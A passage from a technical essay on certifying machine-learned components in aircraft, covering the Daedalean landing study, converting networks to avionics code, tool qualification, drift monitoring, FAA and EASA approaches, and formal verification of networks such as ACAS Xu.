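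The two studies treat a network much like an imperfect sensor. The developer first measures how wrong it is on single images and then calculates how those errors pass through the rest of the system. The landing study of Balduzzi and colleagues, a joint project of Daedalean and the FAA from September 2020 to September 2021, applied this method to an actual aircraft. Its system has four steps:

1. A first network finds the runway in the camera image and cuts it out.
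2. A second network estimates six quantities from the cut-out, such as the point where the two edges of the runway would meet, and how uncertain each estimate is.
3. A geometric formula converts the six quantities into the aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway.
4. A Kalman filter, a standard tool in navigation, combines successive positions with a model of how aircraft move.

The criticality level depends on whether a pilot or the aircraft itself uses the guidance. For a system that only advises a pilot in good daylight, the team classed undetected wrong guidance as major and gave the guidance function level C. If the system lands the aircraft itself, the same error could cause the aircraft to fly into the ground, so the function needs level A. In discussing the same landing system, EASA assumes failures up to hazardous even for an advisory display. A hazardous failure normally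 calls for level B, so EASA's example could fall outside its limit for learned components.

For the second network, the team divided each error by the standard deviation the network had predicted for it. The results roughly followed a normal distribution, which allows a tighter bound than Hoeffding's. For the horizontal position of the meeting point, for example, the average error was 0.284 predicted standard deviations, and the bound put the true average between 0.255 and 0.313. The chance that any bound in the set fails is at most one in ten million.

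The team disclosed that it reached this high confidence by using validation images in place of a test set and calculating the bounds as if it had a million of them. It estimated that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that labeling them would take 20 people about six weeks. It also excluded one runway where the network's errors were biased in one direction, probably because there was too little training data for that runway.

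Leaving out the runway seems the most serious of these shortcuts. An error that stays the same throughout an approach doesn't average out over thousands of images, and the filter can't remove it. If one runway in a fairly small collection produces such an error, others in service probably will too, and more images of the runways already in the collection would not reveal them. For such errors, the relevant sample size is closer to the number of runways than to the number of images.

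The errors were also correlated from one image to the next. On the training approaches, this correlation took about three seconds to fade, or 18 images at six per second. A million images therefore give about as much information about the average error as 56,000 independent ones, and the margin in the example grows from about 0.03 to 0.12. The team had left some slack by assuming a spread of up to 5, when the observed values were all below 0.75. The correlation alone probably doesn't invalidate the bound, but a full assessment would have to include it.

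To see how the errors affect a landing, the team simulated two approaches from 3 km out, one straight and one curved, 20 times each. It drew random errors from the bounded distributions and passed them through the geometry and the filter. Without a filter, the positions were noisy, especially on the curved approach. A simple moving average over two seconds helped but left some outliers, and the Kalman filter removed the large ones. When an aircraft is lined up within 1 km of the runway, the geometry gives nearly the right distance, height and glide slope even if the six quantities are slightly wrong.

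These simulations treated the errors in successive images as independent, which has a large effect on the final failure rate, as the study's calculation for false runways shows. The system locks on to a runway only after the first network has detected it in several consecutive images. If false detections are independent and land anywhere in the image, the chance that *k* of them in a row fall within a region covering a fraction *A* of the image is at most (*A* × *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance of a false detection in one image.

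With *p* at 1%, *A* at a tenth and three images in a row, the result is 0.001³, or one in a billion. A mediocre network would then meet the figure for catastrophic failures, but only if its errors in successive images were independent. A straight stretch of road that causes a false detection in one image will probably cause one in the next two as well. If the three false detections always occur together, the rate goes back to one in 1,000, a million times higher. Balduzzi and colleagues treat such cases as systematic errors that good data and careful verification should have removed earlier. This approach relies heavily on complete data, and there is still no agreed measure of completeness. They divided the aircraft's possible positions into 1,000 boxes, found that their own data filled only about 70% of them, and judged the data incomplete.

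The study does not give a failure rate for the whole system. The team writes that a complete analysis would simulate a very large number of approaches and compare the results with the system's requirements. In March 2021 the team flew the system in Florida, making eighteen approaches over two flights. Guidance dropped out temporarily on two approaches of the first flight. On the second flight it was slightly inaccurate because of an error in the runway database, which improving the network would not have prevented. Even if all eighteen approaches had been perfect, the failure rate could still have been 15%.

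### Which objectives still lack a method

The grading table appears to require a developer at level D to test performance, stability and robustness, but not to provide the generalisation bound or the analysis of the learning algorithm. From level C, all sixteen objectives apply. The only stricter grade requires independence, so levels B and A add no new kinds of evidence about training.

As criticality increases, the numerical targets become stricter much faster than the list of objectives grows. The tolerable rate is 100 times lower for a hazardous failure than for a major one. An error-free test therefore has to be 100 times longer, and shrinking a Hoeffding margin in proportion to the target requires 10,000 times as many samples.

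EASA regards three of the objectives as unfinished: the generalisation bound (LM-04), its verification (LM-14) and robustness (LM-13). It expected the MLEAP project to refine the suggested methods for all three. EASA published its concept paper two months before MLEAP ended, so the paper describes these results as still to come. The project has not settled the matter since, and in February 2026 Werner and colleagues still found official guidance on methods lacking.

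Of the three, robustness affects the most projects because it applies even at level D. A developer can choose a reasonable set of foggy, snowy and adversarial images, but EASA does not specify how many are enough. At level D, the authority and the applicant can probably settle this by judgement, as the FAA and Collins did for their cruising altitude network. At level C, they also have to agree on a bound. At present, the only practical way to get one is from a large independent test, and the landing study shows how hard it is to make a test on camera images independent.

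## Deployment, tool qualification and changes in service

After training, the landing aid's network is stored in a format specific to the software that trained it. The developer has to convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and a mistake in the conversion could invalidate the earlier test results.

### From training file to avionics software

The first eight of EASA's objectives for this stage run from the requirements for the conversion to a repeat of the performance test.

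| Objective | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| IMP-01 | Writes requirements for the conversion, including running time, memory and how far the installed model's answers may differ from the trained model's |
| IMP-02 | Checks that these requirements and the description of the trained model are right |
| IMP-03 | Passes any new requirements to the system engineers and safety assessors |
| IMP-04 | Lists every conversion and optimisation, the tools involved, and the effect on the model |
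| IMP-05 | Builds the software or hardware under the usual standards, such as DO-178C |
| IMP-06 | Shows that no step has damaged the properties verified earlier |
| IMP-07 | Assesses the differences between the training computer and the aircraft's computer |
| IMP-08 | Repeats the performance test with the installed model |

The developer then repeats the stability and robustness tests (IMP-09 and IMP-10), tests the model inside the full component with realistic sensor connections (IMP-11), and confirms that verification is complete (IMP-12). A developer who runs the complete verification on the aircraft's computer can skip IMP-07.

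For the landing aid, the developer first freezes the network by turning its weights into constants and deleting the parts needed only for training. The developer then translates the network into an exchange format, generates C code and compiles it for the aircraft's processor. Each step could change the network's outputs. EASA allows optimisations at this stage, such as a different number format, only if the outputs stay within the tolerance from IMP-01. Optimisations that change the model's behaviour fall under LM-06 in the learning stage.

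EASA says graphics processors will need new guidance for this stage because their timing can vary and their parts can interfere with one another in complex ways.

### How rounding changes an answer

Suppose training gives the two-altimeter alert these weights:

h₁ = max(0, 0.37x₁ − 0.37x₂), h₂ = max(0, 0.37x₂ − 0.37x₁), score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.37

This is network 1 with its score multiplied by 0.37, so it still raises the alert when the readings differ by more than 1,000 feet. To save memory, the developer stores each weight as a whole number of fixed-size steps but keeps the constant at full precision. The nearest value to 0.37 is 0.375 with 8 bits and steps of 1/64, and 0.25 with 4 bits and steps of 1/4.

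| Storage | Weight | Score for readings of 2,000 and 3,200 feet | Alert? | Difference at which alerts begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.37 | 0.074 | Yes | 1,000 feet |
| 8 bits | 0.375 | 0.080 | Yes | 987 feet |
| 4 bits | 0.25 | −0.070 | No | 1,480 feet |

If the requirement allows alerts to begin anywhere between 950 and 1,050 feet, the 8-bit version passes and the 4-bit version fails.

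Nobody can work out such a threshold by hand for a large network. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) starts from the margin between the trained model's error and the maximum allowed. If the average error may be at most 0.07 and the trained model's is 0.053, the margin is 0.017. If the conversion changes no answer by more than that, the installed model must still meet the requirement, because the average error can't grow by more than the largest single change. The engineer who converts the network needs only this margin and the trained model's answers, and doesn't need the correct answers.

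The team from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, using 4,288 samples. The smallest margin, 0.008, came from a requirement on R², the share of the variation in the helicopter's true weight that the model explains. The requirement was an R² of at least 0.83, and the trained model scored 0.841.

| Number format | Largest change in any answer | Within 0.008? |
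|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point, FP16 | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point, BF16 | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

The two 16-bit floating-point formats take the same memory, but BF16 uses fewer of its bits for precision. Only the results in the first row come from avionics hardware; the team ran the other formats on a server.

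The margin of 0.008 seems too generous. Its formula uses the model's average signed error, −0.017, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. If rounding pushed every answer further from the truth, the formula should instead use the average size of the errors, 0.053, and the margin would shrink to about 0.003. The 14-bit and 16-bit integers would still pass, but FP16 would be at the limit.

### Requiring identical answers

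The same five engineers later set a stricter target in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026). The installed network had to give exactly the same answers as the trained one. They assumed level C and followed DO-178C and the draft ED-324. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format matched the trained network's answers on the whole test set.

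The ninth failed because its processor used fused multiply-add, which multiplies and adds in one operation and rounds only once. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 normally gives 0, because 1.5129 rounds to 1.51 before the subtraction. A fused operation gives 0.0029, which is more accurate but differs from what the trained model computed. Turning off fused operations in the compiler settings fixed the mismatch.

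The installed network gave the same answers as the trained network on all 2,110 test samples, so the team could credit it with the trained network's accuracy, an average error of 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight against a limit of 3%. The comparison doesn't prove that the two versions agree on every input.

The engineers also had to change the network itself. Its original design used exponentials, which are slow on avionics processors, and a function with no upper limit, which could produce numbers too large to store. They replaced both with a function that clips values to between 0 and 1. They could then use a formal method to calculate the range of every intermediate result and show that none would overflow. This change can reduce accuracy, and the team would train the network further if it no longer met its requirements. Under EASA's scheme, that work belongs to the learning stage.

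### Why the comparison has to cover the whole component

DO-178C checks each piece of software separately against its own requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, these checks are not enough under the draft ED-324 to establish fidelity to the trained model, and the developer can assess that fidelity only on the integrated system or software.

Suppose the developer splits the landing aid's network between two processors, and each half may differ from the original by up to 0.01. If the second half multiplies small changes in its input by eight, an error of 0.01 in the first half becomes 0.08, and the second half can add another 0.01. The final output can then differ from the original network's by 0.09, even though both halves passed their tests. A tighter tolerance for the first half would help, but the amplification varies with the input, and its worst case is hard to find in a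 large network.

In the helicopter study, a single piece of software contains the whole model, so testing that software also tested the integrated model.

### Describing a model without ambiguity

Programmers who implement a network need an unambiguous description of it. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail, each including the previous one.

| Level | What the description adds | A question it answers |
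|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics | Which function does each layer apply? |
| SL1 | Number formats | What is 127 + 1 in an 8-bit format that ends at 127? |
| SL2 | Order of operations | Does 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 give 100 or 101 if the computer keeps three digits? |
| SL3 | Use of the hardware | Does the processor fuse multiplication and addition? |

The most widely used exchange format, ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), more or less reaches SL0. Some of its definitions lack important details, and it doesn't specify what happens when a result is outside the range of the number format, so two programmers could follow the same ONNX file correctly and write programs that give different results.

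A working group called SONNX is writing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems. Nicolas Valot, a co-author of the SONNX proposal, and colleagues call the approach promising. But they say that few people in machine learning use the format, and that its strict definitions prevent programmers from adapting the calculations to particular hardware, which makes the code slower. For the weight estimator, they kept ordinary ONNX and wrote a formal design of the algorithm by hand.

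Ordinary deployment software interprets the model file as it runs. It accepts almost any network, assigns calculations to chips at run time, and may reduce precision. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) consider this acceptable for mainstream products but not for highly critical ones. They add formal definitions to NNEF, a model exchange format.

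The alternative is to generate fixed C code in advance, which engineers can review, test and time like any other avionics software. ACETONE, a research tool, does this for single-core processors. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several cores by working out in advance which core does what, and analyses the longest time the code could take. These generators still support a limited range of networks, and none that the Airbus and ONERA team considered could handle the type of layer in the team's first weight estimator.

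### When a tool needs qualification

A faulty code generator can introduce an error into aircraft software, and a faulty test program can fail to detect one. DO-330, the aviation standard for tool qualification, sets out the evidence a developer needs before relying on a tool. The amount of evidence depends on the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from 1, the strictest, to 5. DO-178C assigns this level based on the tool's role and the criticality level of the software.

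| Role of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks something, and the developer also uses the result to skip other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It only checks something | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool does not need qualification if the developer verifies its output by other means. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) adds that qualification applies only to a particular use and is the tool user's responsibility, although vendors can supply much of the evidence.

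The helicopter project used both options. Its code generator was qualified, so the team didn't test the generated code in detail or analyse its data and control flow. A short script extracted the weights from the ONNX file, and the study does not mention qualifying it. If the script had swapped two tables of weights, the comparison of answers would almost certainly have exposed the mistake.

A training framework belongs in the first row of the table because the weights it produces are used on the aircraft. Qualifying one would be a huge task, since these frameworks are large and change often. Under EASA's objective LM-03, a framework needs qualification only to the extent that the developer relies on it as evidence, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say the preferred approach is to rely on it as little as possible. A developer who claims that the framework trains every network correctly has to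 qualify it for that claim, but one who treats the weights as untrusted and tests the resulting network independently does not have to qualify the framework.

This exemption is harder to justify for a network than for ordinary code. A reviewer can compare generated code with its design line by line, but there are no correct weights to compare the trained ones with. The check is therefore a statistical test, which would catch a framework fault that makes the network worse overall but might miss one that affects only rare inputs. The test program also needs some scrutiny, because a bug that counts misses as hits would let a bad network pass.

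In the level D workflow of Dmitriev and colleagues, training comes before the software life cycle, so on their reading DO-178C's rules on tools don't apply to the training framework either. Dmitriev, Holzapfel and others discussed tools in a 2023 paper, *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development*.

In September 2026 EASA applied the same principle to development tools that contain AI. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, the qualification effort should match the risk. Outside aviation, the draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

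### Watching for drift

Once the landing aid is in service, its developer has to check that the assumptions behind the tests still hold. Under EASA's objectives SA-02 and SA-03, the developer decides before approval what data to record, which measures to track and over what period, and what thresholds should trigger action. The system also has to check its inputs against the operational design domain, and its outputs against limits on performance and confidence (EXP-05 to EXP-07).

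Operators check the recordings to see whether crews are using the system safely, the developer checks them for declining performance, and investigators use them to reconstruct accidents. Only accident reconstruction requires a recorder that survives a crash.

Drift is a change in the inputs, or in how they relate to the right answers, after the developer has collected the data. It can do harm even when every input stays inside the permitted range. With the error rates used earlier (5% in snow and 0.1% otherwise), the landing aid misses about 0.15% of runways when 1% of landings are in snow. If the airline adds northern routes and that share rises to 5%, the miss rate more than doubles to about 0.35%, even though the network is the same and snow was always in its domain.

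The developer would notice the snow long before the extra misses. Over 200 landings, the expected number of snowy landings rises from 2 to 10, while expected misses rise only from 0.3 to 0.7, too small a change to distinguish from chance. An alarm set at seven snowy landings would detect the increase in snow 88% of the time and go off falsely 0.4% of the time if landings were independent. But snow comes in spells, so the evaluation period should cover at least a whole winter.

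Performance is harder to track when the right answer is unavailable in flight. A helicopter, for example, has no sensor to measure its weight, which is why Airbus wants the estimator. EASA expects good methods to emerge from experience in service, but *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes practical guidance for this phase as vague and dependent on processes that developers and operators devise themselves.

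### What a change makes the developer repeat

EASA lists four kinds of change to an approved component and goes through its objectives for each.

| Change | Example | What the developer repeats | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Approval for another airport | Most data work, training results, the generalisation bound, tests and conversion | Model architecture and training requirements |
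| Application | Detecting drones as well as aircraft | Practically everything | Very little |
| Development environment | A newer version of the training framework | All training and conversion objectives | The domain and the data |
| Inference platform | A different processor | All conversion objectives | The domain, the data and the training |

In every case, the developer also repeats the final checks that verification is complete. A new training framework causes more work than a new processor, so manufacturers have good reason to keep an old framework running for as long as they support the product.

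The list has no separate entry for retraining with more data. The closest match is probably the first row, which covers new data and new training with the same architecture. The helicopter team reduces the software part of this work by storing the weights as parameter data items, separate from the program, so new weights leave the code and its evidence unchanged. To make this safe, the team limits the overall size of the weights and designs the code to work for any weights within that limit.

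This answers only part of the objection that Dmitriev and colleagues raised to parameter data items. The helicopter method shows that new weights can't make the program overflow, but it doesn't show that they give good estimates, so the developer still has to repeat the performance tests.

A better average score may not be enough. If the old network missed 40 of 10,000 test runways and the new one misses 30, including 20 that the old one found, crews could meet failures at airports where the system used to work. A careful developer would examine the new failures separately.

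### Frozen models and changes approved in advance

Each of these updates replaces one frozen model with another. EASA requires applicants to confirm that the system can't learn in operation. The FAA will also begin with models that stay the same after installation.

The main reason to fix a network's weights before deployment is that test evidence applies only to the weights that were tested. If the network adjusted itself after every landing, each new version would need its own test, which could mean another 30,000 approaches without a miss. Nobody would have checked the new training data or labels, and a fleet of 200 aircraft could soon contain 200 different networks under one part number. After an accident, investigators might be unable to reconstruct the version that was running.

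Freezing a model also means that a known weakness remains until the developer has retrained and retested the model and obtained approval. For medical devices, United States law has offered a faster route since December 2022 by allowing the Food and Drug Administration to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and their risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, and the plan may cover automatic updates.

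A plan for the landing aid might let the developer retrain the same architecture for up to 20 more airports. Each new version would have to pass a fresh test of 30,000 approaches and still find the runways that the previous version found. If it failed either requirement, the old version would stay in service. No aviation authority has publicly approved such a plan for a learned component. The closest European equivalent is design organisation approval, which lets an organisation approve minor changes to its own products. This approval relies on the organisation's competence, whereas a medical plan ties the manufacturer to a specific procedure. EASA says it may need new criteria for classifying changes that involve AI.

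A change plan would depend heavily on its acceptance test, because the test would replace the authority's review of each update. A developer could probably run a fresh test for every update at level D, but hardly at stricter levels.

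## Judging the finished model rather than the process

An acceptance test evaluates the weights that will be installed on the aircraft, regardless of how the developer produced them. Some engineers would base most of certification on this kind of evidence. If a careful team and a lucky team produce identical weights, their aircraft will behave identically, and the careful team's records don't make its aircraft safer.

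At the convention Evans covered, Kyle Ford of Collins said his company verifies a feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety", whatever the implementation. Trung Pham, the FAA's chief scientific adviser on machine learning, makes the argument more formally in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (2025). Systems engineers set an item's requirements without regard to how the developer will build it, so Pham concludes that verification of those requirements shouldn't depend on the building method either.

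An authority sees a model's behaviour only indirectly, through test results that depend on how well someone collected and labelled the test data. Dropping the process evidence therefore requires properties that a developer can measure or prove on the finished model.

### How the FAA wants to learn

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in August 2024, describes a machine-learned model as "just a mathematical function". The first step is to show that this function is acceptable. The second is to implement it, which the FAA considers entirely traditional. Like Dmitriev and colleagues, the agency treats the trained network as the lower-level requirements. It accepts that nobody can derive those requirements from the level above, and wants supplemental guidance to address this gap.

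The FAA doesn't want to write that guidance first. It doubts that a single guideline could fit every application, so it prefers to settle individual projects through issue papers and generalise later. It picked out three kinds of application to study:

- a network that stands in for equations too slow to solve in flight
- a network that recognises features of an image, as a monitor
- a network that perceives the aircraft's surroundings

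The Recommended Cruise Level function belongs to the first kind. The FAA also wants to gain experience on aircraft whose loss would matter less. It suggests that level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system that could cause loss of control. In 2024 it thought that, with focused research, agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

Bezzecchi and colleagues call this approach "applications first" and EASA's "standards first". The difference affects the joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model, while EASA mostly worries that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking. If the two authorities ask for different evidence, a manufacturer may have to certify the same network twice.

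The FAA's guidance is also late. The agency planned to draft a policy statement and a policy memo by the end of 2024 and to publish position papers on specific uses of machine learning in early 2026. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of the position papers. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed nothing on 28 September, although a draft could have opened and closed before then. The FAA's *Q4 2025 Small Airplane Issues List* (2025) showed that policy on a related subject, autopilots that adapt in flight, was still in draft.

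Another drawback of learning from projects is that issue papers usually contain an applicant's proprietary information, so the next applicant may not see what the last one agreed to. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy before Congress, a bill that would make the FAA publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) calls for stable policy on subjects that issue papers commonly address.

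### Six characteristics of a model

At meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it thinks determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency expects applicants to use these characteristics to write requirements for each system, then show that the deployed system meets them.

A small example makes the six easier to compare. Suppose a network estimates how many metres an aeroplane will roll after touching down at *v* metres per second:

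distance = 400 + 25 × max(0, *v* − 40) + 10 × max(0, *v* − 60)

The aeroplane brakes at a constant 2 m/s², so the correct stopping distance from speed *v* is *v*²/4. The model must predict this distance to within 30 m across its operational design domain of 40 to 80 m/s. The developer's data contain one landing at each of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 m/s.

| Characteristic | What the FAA means by it | Result for this network |
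|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | 10 m off on average, 25 m at worst |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Inside, 0 to 25 m too long; at 100 m/s, 200 m too short |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | 17 m on average, if all speeds are equally common |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | After 300 independent test landings within 30 m, 95% confidence that no more than 1% of landings will fall outside |
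| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input is disturbed | 25 m for each 1 m/s below 60 m/s, and 35 m above |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Data in five of eight bands of 5 m/s |

Inside its domain, the network's estimate is never more than 25 m too long, but a speed sensor that reads 1 m/s low at 70 m/s shortens the estimate by 35 m. The list helps find problems like this, which neither the training records nor a good average score would reveal. It also shows that at 100 m/s the network gives a plausible estimate of 2,300 m when the aeroplane needs 2,500 m.

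Some of the definitions need work. The FAA classifies behaviour as intended or unintended by whether the input lies inside the domain, so a wrong answer there counts as intended behaviour with an error. By this definition, the faulty two-altimeter network, which never raises an alert when the first altimeter reads high, would have no unintended behaviour. Its fault would appear under precision, and only if the data included such readings. "Level of confidence" could mean confidence in the model as a whole, as in the table, or in a single answer.

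The network's expected error depends on how the aircraft is used. If nearly all landings are at 65 to 75 m/s, the average error rises from 17 to 23 m, because the network is least accurate around 70 m/s. A developer therefore has to know how often each speed occurs. EASA asks for this kind of representativeness, but the FAA's list leaves it out.

Data completeness can't be determined from the finished weights, so even the FAA's list includes some evidence about development. Pham makes the people who write the training software responsible for learning assurance, those who develop the model responsible for its behaviour, and the applicant responsible for the aircraft. Under EASA's scheme, the applicant has to provide the learning assurance too. An applicant who trains with a free, public framework is unlikely to find anyone else willing to take responsibility for it, and would have to rely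 on the evidence about the model's behaviour.

The six characteristics have no assigned thresholds or criticality levels. Applicants at levels D and B would presumably report the same six characteristics but set different limits, and the FAA has not yet explained publicly how strict those limits should be.

### The Overarching Properties

The characteristics describe a model, but someone still has to argue that they make the system safe. The FAA and NASA have been exploring a framework for that argument called the Overarching Properties. It is meant to replace long lists of objectives with three claims that any safe product should satisfy. C. Michael Holloway of NASA described the framework in 2022. He and another researcher also spelled out the implicit argument in DO-178C.

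- **Intent:** what the developer wrote down is what the aircraft needs.
- **Correctness:** the finished product does what the developer wrote down, in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product beyond what the developer wrote down does no unacceptable harm.

The stopping-distance network could satisfy one property and fail another. It fails intent if crews will also use it on wet runways, where the aeroplane brakes less sharply, because the developer wrote requirements only for dry ones. It satisfies correctness if its error stays within 30 m at every speed from 40 to 80 m/s. It fails innocuity unless something prevents it from giving an estimate at 100 m/s, which is outside that range.

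A developer using the properties can support each claim with any relevant evidence, and the FAA wants the rigour to match the consequences of failure. Structural coverage is one possible kind of evidence for innocuity, but it means so little for a network that the developer can leave it out and offer something better. Under DO-178C, by contrast, an applicant at level C has to meet the coverage objective or explain why not.

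The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. In ordinary software, an unwanted function usually has its own code, which a reviewer can find and delete. A network's response to 100 m/s comes from the same weights as its response to 70 m/s, so the reviewer has no separate code to delete. The FAA planned research, due by the end of 2025, to collect the kinds of aberrant behaviour learned systems show, so designers know what to protect against.

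The most ambitious application so far is the GE Aerospace study of a runway alignment system at level A. The FAA is also working on case studies with NASA and other companies, and considers the approach promising where traditional methods don't readily apply. The approach is still research, and it makes more work for the authority because reviewers have to judge whether an argument for three properties is convincing, which is harder to agree on than which of 71 objectives have not been met.

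### Proving a property by hand

Correctness and part of innocuity are claims about every input in a range, which no sample of tests can establish. Formal verification can sometimes prove them mathematically. The developer states a property by specifying a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must satisfy throughout that region.

The two-altimeter alert is small enough to verify by hand. Here are the two correct networks again, with an alert when the score is above zero:

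- Network 1: h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), score = h₁ + h₂ − 1
- Network 2: h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 5), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), score = 4 − h₁ + 2h₂

The faulty version of network 2 adds h₂ once instead of twice. Both neurons in each network are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which replace negative values with zero.

For example, the region could be all readings with the first altimeter between 4 and 5 and the second between 0 and 1. The two altimeters then differ by at least 3, so the condition is that the score stays above zero. The simplest method, interval propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one step at a time.

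| Step | Network 1 | Network 2 | Faulty network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| h₁ | 3 to 5 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
| h₂ | 0 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Score | 2 to 4 | 0 to 6 | −3 to 1 |

For network 1 the proof is finished. The score is at least 2 for all the infinitely many pairs of readings in the region.

For network 2, the proof fails even though the network is correct, because the lower limit on the score is 0 and the proof needs it to be above zero. Interval propagation calculated this limit by combining the highest h₁ (10) with the lowest h₂ (3). This combination can't occur, since both neurons rise and fall with the same difference, but interval propagation doesn't track how the neurons are related.

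Splitting the region solves the problem here. When x₁ is between 4 and 4.5, h₁ is at most 9.5 and h₂ is at least 3, so the score is at least 4 − 9.5 + 6 = 0.5. When x₁ is between 4.5 and 5, the same calculation gives a score of at least 4 − 10 + 7 = 1. Both halves pass, so the whole region passes.

The faulty network's range of −3 to 1 is inconclusive by itself, but a single test of the network with readings of 4.5 and 0.5 gives a score of −1, which is a counterexample. Verification tools search for counterexamples as well as proofs, so this tool would have caught a fault that complete structural coverage missed.

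A better method keeps the formulas instead of the numbers. When x₁ is at least x₂, both neurons of network 2 are active (not replaced with zero), and the score simplifies to x₁ − x₂ − 1. When x₁ is smaller, only the first neuron is active, and the score is x₂ − x₁ − 1. These two cases cover every permitted reading, and in both the score is above zero exactly when the altimeters differ by more than 1, which proves the entire requirement.

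Verifying a network is difficult because there are so many cases to check. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification tools avoid checking most of these combinations by showing that many neurons can only be in one state within a given region of inputs.

### ACAS Xu

A network with 300 ReLUs became the standard test of these methods. It comes from work on ACAS Xu, a system that advises a drone on how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The system's lookup tables take about 2 gigabytes. Researchers compressed an early version of them into 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft), six layers of 50 neurons, and about 13,000 weights and constants. The five outputs are scores for "clear of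 conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a tool that could verify networks of this size, and tried it on ten properties. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying fast towards the drone. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks on which the team tested it. Some of the other proofs took many hours, and a few attempts ran out of time.

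Progress since then has been fast. VNN-COMP, an annual competition held since 2020, has an ACAS Xu benchmark that turns the ten properties into 186 questions about particular networks. The best tools have answered all 186, with a limit of about two minutes each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Reluplex had already found 36 of these violations, 35 of them of a single property. Under that property, "clear of conflict" must not be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. When a network violates a property, someone who knows the system has to decide which of the two is wrong.

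The competition also includes far larger networks, such as VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The questions about VGG-16 are much narrower, for example whether its answer stays the same if the pixels of one photograph change very slightly. A tool may answer such a question and still fail on a much smaller network when the question covers a wide range of inputs, because difficulty depends heavily on how many neurons could be either active or inactive within that range. The organisers also choose questions that separate good tools from better ones. The percentage of questions a tool solves is therefore weak evidence of whether it could prove a property of an avionics network.

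The ten properties also don't cover whether the aircraft collide, which matters most. Each property concerns a single piece of advice, while an encounter involves a series of them. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters in which the compressed networks gave the advice. Even with the simplifying assumptions of perfect sensors, a drone that obeys instantly and an intruder that flies straight, they found collisions. This is a reason not to treat a set of proved properties as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence against ACAS Xu itself, because the networks were an early research prototype.

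### Properties that nobody can write down

For a camera, the problem arises earlier, in defining the input region. The requirement "if the image contains a runway, find it" applies to all images that contain a runway, but nobody can define that set in terms of pixel values, which is largely why a learned component is needed.

Developers can prove something weaker, that the network still finds the runway in a given photograph when every pixel value changes by up to one step. This is useful against noise, but proofs for 10,000 photographs cover only 10,000 tiny regions of the input space, and a photograph of a new airport at dusk lies in none of them. Whether the network works there is still a statistical question about data, so developers again need the generalisation bounds, with all their difficulties.

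Supporters of formal verification can reply that this is also true of conventional software. A proof of ordinary code covers only its written requirements, and the argument that Holloway and Graydon found in DO-178C has the same limit. The reply works for networks with a few physical inputs, such as speeds and distances, because engineers can write requirements for them in the usual way. I don't think it works for the camera, because its main function has no written specification precise enough for a proof.

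### What proof could offer at levels A and B

Proof is more practical for small networks with few inputs, and it could help most where testing is weakest. A test that supports a failure rate of one in a billion would need about three billion independent samples without an error. A proof covers every input in a given region, so it has no sampling error.

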